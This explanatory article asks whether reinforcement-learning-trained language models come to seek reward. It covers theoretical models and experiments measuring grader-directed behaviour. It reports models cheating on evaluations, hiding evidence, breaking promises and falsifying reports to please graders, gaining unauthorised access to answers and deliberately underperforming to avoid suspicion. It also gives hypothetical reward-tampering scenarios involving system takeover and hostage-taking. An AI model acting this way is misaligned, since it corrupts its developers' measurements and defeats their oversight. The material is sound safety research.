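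Cheating can also corrupt the measurements that developers use to decide whether a grader is good enough. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheats as failures, 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

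Yet METR was partly reassured, because the misconduct was overt enough for OpenAI to detect and report it. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. The low rates in Gray Swan's tests six months later could mean that OpenAI had trained its models to cheat less, or that the models had become better at cheating unnoticed. METR thinks a conventional test before release cannot settle which is true, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

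## When would a trained agent come to value its reward?

A model that rarely cheats may care about the task, or it may care about its score and expect to be caught. Turner's case for tolerating an imperfect reward holds only if training seldom produces agents that care mainly about their scores. In 2022 he argued that training wouldn't produce such agents.

### Turner's argument about timing

Training strengthens the computations that led to a reward. Turner argued that the pursuit of reward would become an agent's main aim only if it took hold early, before other aims had formed. But at the start of reinforcement learning the agent doesn't know that reward exists, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. By the time it finds out, it already cares about other things. People likewise come to value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward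 system.

This empirical claim is separate from Turner's point that reward is not by definition an agent's goal. The claim fits an agent like the robot in his diamond story, which learns from a person pressing a button. He noted at the time that he had not analysed what would happen if designers started with a pretrained language model.

In December 2025 Turner withdrew the argument about timing. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward. Suppose that, in some attempts at a coding task, its reasoning covers which cases the tests probably check. If those attempts score well, training can strengthen that kind of reasoning like any other.

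Turner gave two more reasons why he had come to consider reward optimisation more likely. First, models learn from their training text that clever AI systems are always trying to get reward, and a model that takes itself to be a clever AI system may act out this stereotype. Second, he had come to think that it is fairly easy to give a language model a chosen priority, such as reward. Developers could tell a model to pursue reward, and could also train it on records of its attempts. The second reason shows that someone could build such a system on purpose, but it hardly bears on whether one would arise by accident.

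Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce what he calls a reward optimiser. This is a system that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. If its task were to eat pizza, it would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. His first prediction turns out wrong if a credible published result shows a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these criteria:

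- Given a clear choice, it picks a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward, and doesn't merely complete the task in an unintended way.

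His second prediction would be refuted only if the first were refuted and there were also evidence that the stereotype did not cause the result. Researchers could provide that evidence by reproducing the result in a model trained on no text about AI, showing that it persists after they reliably remove the stereotype, or tracing it to the training dynamics alone.

The third criterion sets a high bar, because a model could choose every action by reasoning about what its grader rewards, and so be a thorough reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense, without ever interfering with the signal. Such a model would not contradict Turner's predictions. It is also unclear where the signal begins. One reader gave the example of a model that had to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. That reader thought this looked like an attack on the reward, but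 another replied that a timer only supplies an input to the reward function, as a camera might.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Knowing about reward makes reward-seeking possible, but training also has to favour it over other ways of scoring well. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris analyse this competition in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an agent as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what it does. A pattern spreads if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. For a coding agent, the causes and effects run roughly like this:

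passing tests and pleasing the reward model → reward → influence on the deployed agent → long-term results

Anything along this chain might motivate an agent. To judge how strongly training would favour a motive, Mallen and Shlegeris ask what an agent with that motive would do in training, and whether those actions would increase the motive's influence. They describe three kinds of motive that can lead an agent to earn as much reward as possible.

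*Fitness-seekers* want influence on the deployed agent for its own sake, or want a direct cause of it, such as reward. *Schemers* want a consequence of that influence. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run can't make many during training, so it seeks reward to keep its influence until later. *Kludges* are bundles of narrower drives, such as flattering the reward model and giving wrong answers that a faulty test marks as correct. Neither drive earns full reward alone, but a well-balanced bundle can.

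Training strengthens some motives only while the agent lacks certain options. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the training logs. As long as passing the tests is its best way to raise that number, the number and the reward rise together, and training strengthens the motive. If the agent learns to edit the logs directly, the number rises without the reward, and training no longer strengthens the motive.

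The motive that developers intend may earn less reward than all three. If one test in ten rewards a wrong answer, an agent that always answers correctly earns an average of 0.9, while one that gives whatever answer each test rewards earns 1. Developers can remove this disadvantage by correcting the reward. They can also instruct the agent to give the answers the tests reward, a method called *inoculation prompting*, so that an obedient agent earns full reward too. But even with a perfect reward, the honest agent only matches the reward-seeker, since both earn 1. So Christiano's first step could stop training from favouring reward-seeking, but could not make training select against it.

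When several motives earn the same reward, other factors determine which one the agent learns. Mallen and Shlegeris call these factors *implicit priors*, and the main ones favour different motives. Simplicity favours a single aim that works everywhere. In an unfamiliar environment, a kludge of separate habits may include no suitable one, while a reward-seeker can work out what will score well, and training then strengthens its way of choosing. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, and then one habit for each would be enough. Speed favours habits, because the agent need not work out what the grader will reward. It also favours reward-seekers over schemers, which have to reason about why reward serves their goal as well as how to get it.

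Some people expect schemers to be common because many different long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme. One reader objected that counting goals is not a valid argument without some account of which goals a neural network tends to learn. The objection seems right, since a language model trained on English hardly ever produces nonsense strings of letters, even though most possible strings are nonsense.

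Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect dangerously capable systems to maximise their reward perfectly, because no developer will train them for long enough. Current models stay fairly close to what they learned in pretraining, and many finish reinforcement learning without trying hacks that would have increased their reward. The outcome can also depend on what happens early in training. If an agent is caught and penalised for a hack, it may never try the subtler version that would have earned more reward.

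The model's largest omission may be the agent's reflection on its own aims. A reader pointed out this gap, and Mallen later agreed that reflection might be the dominant influence on what an AI system wants. An agent that examined its motives could endorse or reject them for reasons that reward had not shaped.

### Three things a fitness-seeker might want

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several neighbouring motives equally seriously. The classic reward-seeker wants a high total reward on the current *episode*, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another agent might care only about how strongly training will reinforce the action it is taking now. In simple policy-gradient training that depends on the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

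return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.5 one step later. The return is 1 for the first option and 0.75 for the second, so an agent that wants return takes the 1, while an agent that wants the highest total reward waits for the 1.5. Developers usually give language models a single reward at the end of a task. Every action in the task then leads to that one reward, so the two agents behave identically and training can't favour either.

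The third kind, an *influence-seeker*, wants to shape the deployed agent's behaviour and will give up reward to do so. Developers can unintentionally select for it by discarding or retraining every model they catch grabbing reward. A plain reward-seeker cares only about the current episode, so it will not last long under this policy, but an influence-seeker has a reason to leave the reward alone whenever taking it would put its deployment at risk. Even after developers remove visible reward-seeking, the remaining motive may still not be the one they intended.

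### Why the starting odds matter

If two motives earn equal reward, the one that is more common at the start of training has an advantage. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), by an alignment research group, derives this from the policy-gradient rule:

change in preference for an option = learning rate × its probability × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a model completes a task out of concern for the user in 20% of its attempts, completes it out of concern for its score in 10%, and fails in the other 70%. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Attempts from either motive beat the average reward by the same amount, but the first motive is twice as likely, so the training rule strengthens it twice as much. If training follows this rule in very small steps, by the time the model succeeds in 93% of its attempts, concern for the user accounts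 for 80% and concern for its score for 13%, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 6:1. If the two starting percentages had been swapped, the model would have ended up mostly concerned with its score, and its success rate would have risen in exactly the same way.

Chance also affects real training, because it estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic simulated this with two options that started out equally likely, some runs ended with one option dominant and some with the other, especially when each step used few attempts and a high learning rate.

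Unequal rewards change the long-run result. In another of Geodesic's cases, hacking always earns 1, while honest work earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only four-fifths of the tasks. If hacking starts out rare enough, the model learns honest work first, but further training shifts it to hacking. A good starting point therefore delays the problem, and that may be enough if developers stop training in time.

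These are equations rather than experiments on language models. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, though on models deliberately built to contain competing policies. Reinforcement learning on one set of questions raised accuracy on that set and cut accuracy on another to 0%, even though both sets contained the same underlying questions under different labels. Training had selected the policy that did well on the trained set, without destroying the model's knowledge.

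A motive can also be too rare for training to reinforce. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models had to learn when to abandon a key that usually worked and switch to a hammer. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, the models did not learn it in any of 90 training runs. Training kept rewarding the key instead, and reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The same could happen to reward-seeking if a model almost never thinks about its grader, even where reward-seeking would earn more reward.

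### Training on many tasks at once

Geodesic's models have only one task, whereas companies train on a large variety. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post from the safety lab Apollo Research, uses a toy model to ask how variety affects reward-seeking. In each environment, the agent reasons about reward in a fraction p of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of s, the reward-seeking skill. In the other attempts it relies on habits suited to that environment, and earns l, the local skill. Its expected reward is then

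expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Training can raise this by changing any of the three quantities. All of them lie between 0 and 1, so it is convenient to follow their log-odds, which for p is ln(p / (1 − p)). In a single environment, following the gradient changes the log-odds at these rates:

- for p: p(1 − p)(s − l)
- for s: α × p × s(1 − s)
- for l: β × (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

The constants α and β are the *learnabilities* of the two skills, or how fast each improves with practice. Reasoning about reward becomes more common only while s is greater than l, and the difference between them is the *skill gap*. When p is small, almost all the practice goes to the local skill, which may close the gap before p grows much. Reward-seeking can still become dominant if local skill improves slowly, or even without an initial skill gap if s improves fast enough to open one.

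Variety in training environments matters because what an agent learns in one can transfer to others. An agent that learns to work out what the grader rewards in a coding task may do the same in a mathematics task, but a trick for one spreadsheet program may be useless elsewhere.

A simplified case has an exact solution. Suppose the agent starts by reasoning about reward in 1% of its attempts (p = 0.01). Those attempts earn 0.8 and never improve, so α = 0. Local skill starts at l = 0.5, with β = 1. In a single environment, the log-odds of l at first rise about 83 times as fast as those of p. Now suppose the agent trains in N identical environments at once, and that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers completely between them while local skill doesn't transfer at all. Training then pushes p up N times as strongly, but l improves no faster than before. The table shows how common reasoning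 about reward has become by the time local skill reaches 0.8.

| Number of environments | Attempts in which the agent reasons about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 120 | 27% |
| 130 | 99% |

The critical number, at which the share reaches half, is about 123. If the agent starts by reasoning about reward in only 0.1% of its attempts, the critical number is about 1,200, so a habit that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments to reach half. Past the point where the skills are equal, this case would slowly favour local habits again, because s stays at 0.8. In the full model, s can keep improving too.

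The post's simulations varied how similar the environments were, how quickly the agent learned in them and where it started. On logarithmic scales, the critical number still fell roughly along a straight line as the initial probability rose, provided that reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. This leads to the post's main hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. That would be a problem for developers, who vary training to make models more generally capable.

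### Objections to the toy model

The result depends heavily on how little local skill transfers. One reader said that arithmetic skill carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking, and the post's author agreed that many abstract reasoning skills are like this. In the simplified case, if 1% of each improvement in local skill carried over to every other environment, adding environments would speed up local learning too. Relative to local learning, the push on p could then be at most 100 times as strong as in a single environment. Reasoning about reward would stay below about 6% when local skill caught up, however many environments there were.

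The same reader wanted the model to account for the time an agent spends thinking about the grader. If this thinking adds nothing to the agent's existing habits, training should remove it. In the simplified case, if a penalty on long reasoning lowers the reward for attempts that involve this thinking from 0.8 to 0.7, the critical number rises from about 123 to about 300. The post's author, however, suspects that a more realistic agent would use its local skill while reasoning about reward. That would make reward-seeking easier to learn, because improvements in local skill would no longer close the gap.

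Mallen found learnability a useful addition to the behavioural selection model, but was unsure whether it favours agents that think explicitly about reward or agents with more specific drives. Thinking explicitly about reward might lead an agent to try better strategies and apply what it learns to other situations. But more specific drives might make good strategies easier to notice.

In the comments, the author explained that the model separates agents that think about the grading process from those that merely act in ways that score well, and that it isn't meant to separate good outcomes from bad ones. Another reader replied that this conflates whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as a part of the world it could change. For example, a health assistant rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and step count might plan carefully to force the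 user into endless exercise without considering an attack on the reward signal. An agent could also think about its grader constantly and still treat the grading as fixed, so the post's hypothesis and Turner's prediction about attempts to influence the signal could both be right.

The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic and considers existing training runs too complicated to test them on. The author therefore proposes simpler test cases, using environments where reasoning about reward gives a known advantage and a language model fine-tuned to reason about reward more often. Researchers could then train the model on one environment at a time, measure how much transfers, and see whether the variety of environments has the predicted effect.

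### Conditions for reward-seeking

These theories suggest that reward-seeking is most likely to take over when five conditions hold.

1. **The agent has a concept of its grader early enough.** Pretraining supplies this for language models. Turner's 2022 argument may still apply to systems that start reinforcement learning knowing almost nothing.
2. **It sometimes acts on that concept during training.** The more often it does so at the start, the smaller the advantage that reward-seeking needs. Developers may be able to lower this frequency through what a model reads and imitates beforehand, which is why Geodesic studies models at the point where reinforcement learning begins.
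3. **Acting on it pays at least as well as the alternatives.** It pays better wherever the grader departs from the instructions, or where the agent would otherwise not know what counts as success. Better graders and clearer tasks both reduce the advantage.
4. **The advantage lasts.** It lasts longer if the agent keeps meeting new kinds of task, if local habits are slow to learn and transfer poorly, and if asking what the grader wants transfers well.
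5. **Nothing else in development removes it.** A penalty on long reasoning might do so, or tests with graders that the agent has not trained against. Such tests may also favour an agent that hides the motive.

None of the five conditions has a sharp threshold, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, reward-seeking has no advantage over honest work under a perfect grader, but it could still dominate if it was much more common at the start. Robust rewards therefore work best with a good starting point. For current language models, the first condition clearly holds, and the others hold to degrees that researchers have only begun to measure.

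### Wanting reward for itself

All five conditions apply to both intrinsic and instrumental reward-seeking. In the toy model, training strengthens reasoning about reward because that reasoning leads to high scores, whatever the agent wants the scores for. The five conditions are therefore not enough to make an agent value reward for its own sake.

The agent might never acquire another aim that reward could serve, or it might lose the one it had. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how it could lose that aim. A schemer has an extra rule to seek reward only while this helps its long-term goal. If the best policy in training is always to seek reward, the agent never uses the exception, and the rule may gradually disappear until only the desire for reward is left. This requires training to put some pressure on the unused rule, such as a preference for simpler or faster computation. Without such pressure,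 the rule could remain in the network indefinitely.

The agent's own words are weak evidence of which motive it has. Turner points out that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want the reward for some other purpose, or for its own sake.

A more direct approach is what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*. Developers put the model in a sealed environment, truthfully offer it control over its own training, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about reward on the current episode should accept, even if it knows the developers will retrain it in response. A schemer should usually decline, because retraining might erase its goal.

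If the model accepts the offer, that would be fairly good evidence that it wants reward for its own sake, at least in that setting. A refusal is much harder to interpret. The model may care about its assigned task, or it may be an influence-seeker or a schemer protecting its position. It may also be an intrinsic reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer, perhaps because it expects the developers to interrupt the test. Training a model to accept fewer such offers could make refusals even harder to interpret, since the model might learn to distrust the offers.

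*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model for which such tests did not work. Almost any interaction, especially one that mentioned reward, led the model to reason at length about the environment's real purpose. It worked through several layers of what its testers wanted it to think they wanted, and the resulting text could support nearly any interpretation.

Højmark and colleagues avoid some of this suspicion by changing a model's beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt. They change beliefs about what the grader rewards. Both kinds of reward-seeker act on those beliefs, so the method measures the two together. Separating them would require changing a belief that matters only to the instrumental kind, such as whether a score can affect the model's parameters or its chances of deployment.

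## Evidence of reward-seeking in current models

The most direct measurement of reward-seeking comes from a study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders and recorded whether the models' behaviour changed. They studied four checkpoints (saved copies) from successive stages of an OpenAI o3 training run. The run trained only for capabilities, with no safety training, so these checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released.

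### Why the researchers did not use prompts

The easiest way to give a model a belief is to put it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues told the model in some prompts that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and in others the reverse. Both early and late checkpoints shifted towards whichever style the prompt attributed to the grader. But they could not determine with this method which checkpoint was more reward-seeking. In five other tests that relied on prompts, the early checkpoint scored higher in two, the late one in two, and they tied in the fifth.

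The researchers think the main reason is that a prompt describing a conflict between graders and users looks like a test. A capable model may then try to work out what the testers want, which is an example of *metagaming*, or reasoning about oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one version of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over two other parties by 19 and 40 percentage points. When the researchers added a line hinting that the task was about a subtle bug, the model favoured the other parties by 9 and 5 points.

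Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities training, metagaming had sometimes become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. The model later acts on the claim without seeing it in the prompt. Samuel Marks and colleagues had used similar documents in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) to teach models what reward models prefer, and the models then acted on those preferences. The documents in the 2026 study described only what graders and other parties want, and never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

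A model's response to a belief about the grader alone would not be enough to show that it seeks reward. Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts to write them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Such inferences were a problem in early trials. For example, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about an invented EU law that favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

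To prevent this, the researchers made the grader and another party want opposite things. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, and users prefer the alternative, such as ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines the measure as

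grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and users oppose it − rate of f when the grader opposes f and users prefer it

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 60 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

Percentage points can understate the effect on a feature that is already very common or very rare, so the researchers usually reported the difference in log-odds. A rise from 50% to 90% and a rise from 90% to 98.8% both multiply the odds by about nine, which is a difference of 2.2 in log-odds, although the first is a rise of 40 percentage points and the second of about 9.

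The researchers chose three coding-style questions with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership, and the invented EU law, which served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it. They used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference and matched the amount of text so that no party had an advantage from volume.

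### How the gap changed during training

For each o3 checkpoint, the researchers finetuned 36 models to cover every combination of style, pair of parties and direction. They then examined the models' code in 14 test environments. Ten of these placed a programming task within an ethical conflict, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but in this part of the study the researchers recorded only the code's style.

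On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more. For each of the other three parties, the researchers' statistical model gave a probability of almost 100% that the gap between the grader and that party had grown from the earliest to the latest checkpoints. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to every preference in the documents. However, the preference for users over EU law probably grew a little too.

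The increase also varied by task. It was clear in short Python exercises, but in more realistic programming exercises the probability of an increase was only 60–81%, depending on the other party. In coding tasks with a moral dilemma, the grader's advantage over users was more likely to have fallen than risen. The researchers don't know why. In those settings, the models may seek reward less, or they may fail to recall the documents.

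Recall could also explain part of the overall trend. Among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning in the ten tasks with ethical conflicts, the share that mentioned something from the documents rose from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled a party's preference correctly. The average gap against each party still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% in each case. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tasks, so the result comes from a small and unusual sample.

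Better recall may itself be part of reward-seeking. When the models mentioned preferences from the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader's, even though the documents devoted the same amount of text to each party. The definition of reward-seeking requires that a model think about its grader and act on those thoughts, and a model that readily thinks of its grader while writing code meets the first requirement.

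The researchers also checked whether longer reasoning, their use of log-odds or the removal of garbled answers explained the trend, and none did. They have not yet tested the grader against an alternative closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide. Without that test, they cannot rule out that a model getting better at software engineering favours the grader partly because graders and code often appear together.

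### Breaking a promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also gave models beliefs about honesty. In the test, a model needs an editing tool to finish a programming task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then keep the promise and leave the task unfinished, or break it and complete the task.

One copy of each model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts.

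| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, and so went against the leadership, regardless of which preferences the documents assigned to each. In one transcript the researchers selected, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting it could not finish, reasoned that the grader's unit tests would then fail, and decided to make the commitment and break it.

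This model broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. It broke its promise less often after learning that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model more likely to consider honesty, whichever party favoured it. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

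A similar pattern appeared in another test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader made little difference at the early checkpoint but a large difference at the late one. Both tests resemble situations in the documents, which probably made the beliefs easier to apply. All the evidence that the effect increased during training comes from a single run. The results also do not show how much of the effect would remain after safety training.

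These results come close to contradicting one part of Turner's prediction about reward optimisers. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left the task unfinished for what it believed was a higher reward. But his criteria require a model to try to influence the reward signal itself, which the checkpoint didn't do, so his prediction still stands.

### Testing the method on models with known aims

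Nobody knows what the o3 checkpoints were aiming at, so the researchers also needed models whose aims they had chosen. They finetuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make the training examples, they instructed the original model to serve one of these parties, kept the attempts in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning to present this as the model's own wish.

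In the short Python exercises, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points when the researchers measured its use of comprehensions. But in the other three test environments, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average.

Højmark and colleagues blame this version's training. Even before they gave it any documents, it named users as its priority in only 82% of answers, while the other two versions named the parties they were trained to prioritise in 94% and 99%. The original gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader, and training had moved the gap towards users in all four environments. So the method correctly detected the change, even where it was wrong about which party the finished model favoured.

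Changes in the gap are therefore safer to rely on than its size. If the documents about graders happened to be more believable than those about users, almost any model could seem to favour graders. But as the researchers point out, that could not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that had been given the same documents.

Another test used two models that Redwood Research had trained separately, rewarding them for passing unit tests on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table compares their average grader gap for comprehensions in the short Python exercises with that of the models they came from.

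| Model | Before training to hack rewards | After training to hack rewards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The gpt-oss-120b version changed much more, which matched Redwood's impression that it had internalised the training more. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why the model changed its coding style to suit the grader. After a variant of the finetuning, the researchers asked the hacking model directly which style a party preferred. In 23 of 96 cases it gave no usable answer because it tried to look up the answer in a code repository, on the web or in some other source that wasn't there.

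These two models are more convincing evidence than the three that the researchers made, because their hacking came from reinforcement learning, whereas a small amount of finetuning on examples may only teach a model to talk and act as if it cared about a party. However, the result for Kimi K2.5 was less consistent in other environments, and its gaps in the promise task were smaller or negative.

Retraining can also change a result by chance. In an early version of the experiment with a smaller model, the researchers repeated one setting five times with different selections of documents. At the end of training, the rates were within 4 points of each other, a spread far smaller than most of the gaps they report. This spread probably understates the variation, because any two selections shared more than 80% of their documents.

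A small gap would be hard to interpret in a new model. The researchers had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the finetuning failed. The method also depends on the model accepting the implanted information. In a scan of about 80,000 answers, the researchers found only one in which a model wrote that this information might be a distraction. But the scan would miss any doubts that a model didn't write down, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

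### What models write, do and represent

Evidence from ordinary transcripts is less controlled, but it doesn't require giving a model false beliefs. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about graders. Once, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The models also searched for the grader or read its files in up to a third of attempts.

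These percentages come from tests that give models an unusual reason to think about graders, so they don't show how often models do so in everyday work. The tests also didn't reproduce the main trend, as most easily read signs, such as written plans to satisfy the grader, stayed roughly flat between the early and late checkpoints. If the finetuning results are right, a developer who only read transcripts could have missed the increase.

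Companies have begun to report similar evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before releasing it. Højmark and colleagues summarise several that Anthropic published in 2026. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their work to suit it. A monitor of the model's internal activations also detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

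A model can know that someone is grading it and still do what the user wants, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how often models seek reward. It also can't be compared with the 30–32% for o3, which counts written reasoning in tests chosen to provoke it.

Anthropic's researchers could tell from Claude Fable 5's activations whether it was in an environment that was easy to exploit. This distinction became clearer as training went on, and so did signs that the model was reasoning about graders without writing it down. When the researchers altered its activations to suppress its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation affected what the model did, at least in training. This doesn't prove that the model was seeking reward, because a model that was only trying to do the task well might also earn less if it lost information about what was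 being graded.

An early version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple desire for the highest possible score doesn't explain this unless the model expected to lose more if it was caught.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the high cheating rate in METR's evaluation, also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn what was in a hidden set of tests, rather than to change the grader. Carson Denison and colleagues studied a further step, reward tampering, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Højmark and colleagues cite that work when they warn that a reward-seeker might eventually try to take control of the reward process. Their own experiments measured milder behaviour, because every model in the quotation-mark and promise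 tests could satisfy its grader without interfering with it.

A model that misbehaves to please a grader is not necessarily hostile in general. The article *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* reports that a model's reasoning during misaligned actions never showed it adopting a villainous persona.

### Reward as an end or a means

The o3 results are good evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on its beliefs about the grader, and that this dependence can grow during training. They don't show that any model seeks reward for its own sake, because the method doesn't distinguish intrinsic from instrumental reward-seeking. In one transcript, o3 calls evaluators and graders its highest priority, but the researchers picked that example by hand, and a model's own words are weak evidence of its motive.

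In October 2026, Apollo Research reported reasoning that suggests a model may treat reward as a means. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considered how its present actions might shape future models through training. For example, it reasoned that if it did something misaligned now, training might reinforce the action and make similar ones more likely later. Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. They had not tried to provoke it, and it appeared in environments that did not mention training or future models.

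This concern for later behaviour fits instrumental reward-seeking better than a desire for reward on the current task alone. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a scheming model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers did not want.

Højmark and Newman guess, from reading many transcripts, that update-aware reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, a model might first reason about what the grader will reward and later about how that reward will change it. Nobody has yet traced that shift through a training run. Højmark and Newman want developers to search transcripts from throughout training for this kind of reasoning, as well as testing the final model, and to publish any they find.

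## What follows if an agent values its reward?

A robust reward function might not be enough for an agent that wants reward for its own sake, because the agent may find a way to get a high score without the behaviour that the function rewards.

### The reward is part of the world

In an appendix to *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues that no reward is safe for a capable agent to maximise if the agent values the reward itself. Suppose a procedure produces huge numbers only when good things are happening. Some physical device has to run the procedure, and an agent that can alter the device can make the number even higher. A better specification doesn't help, because the agent can then get its reward without meeting the specification.

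The agent may not need obvious access to the device. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves, so a capable agent could in principle rewrite its score from inside the game. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a hypothetical automated system administrator with a carefully designed reward. The administrator notices that a variable in the computer's memory tracks its reward almost perfectly, and raises the variable far above its normal range. It then starts encrypting the system with its own key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

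Securing the device might not be enough either. In another of their scenarios, a household robot gets its reward from a remote control that works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends an encrypted signal. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever the owner gives less than the maximum reward.

A cap on the reward weakens Turner's argument. If the device can report at most 1, and honest work always earns 1, tampering cannot raise the reward for any step. But honest work may sometimes earn less than 1, and even an agent that always earns 1 may want to make sure it continues to.

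Designers could also penalise tampering, but Turner points out that the penalty lasts only until the agent controls the device. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step. Taking control of the device requires ten steps, each with a penalty of 100, and every later step earns 1. Over a million steps, honest work earns 900,000 and tampering earns 998,990. Tampering earns more once the agent plans more than about 10,100 steps ahead. A penalty a hundred times larger only raises that threshold to about a million steps.

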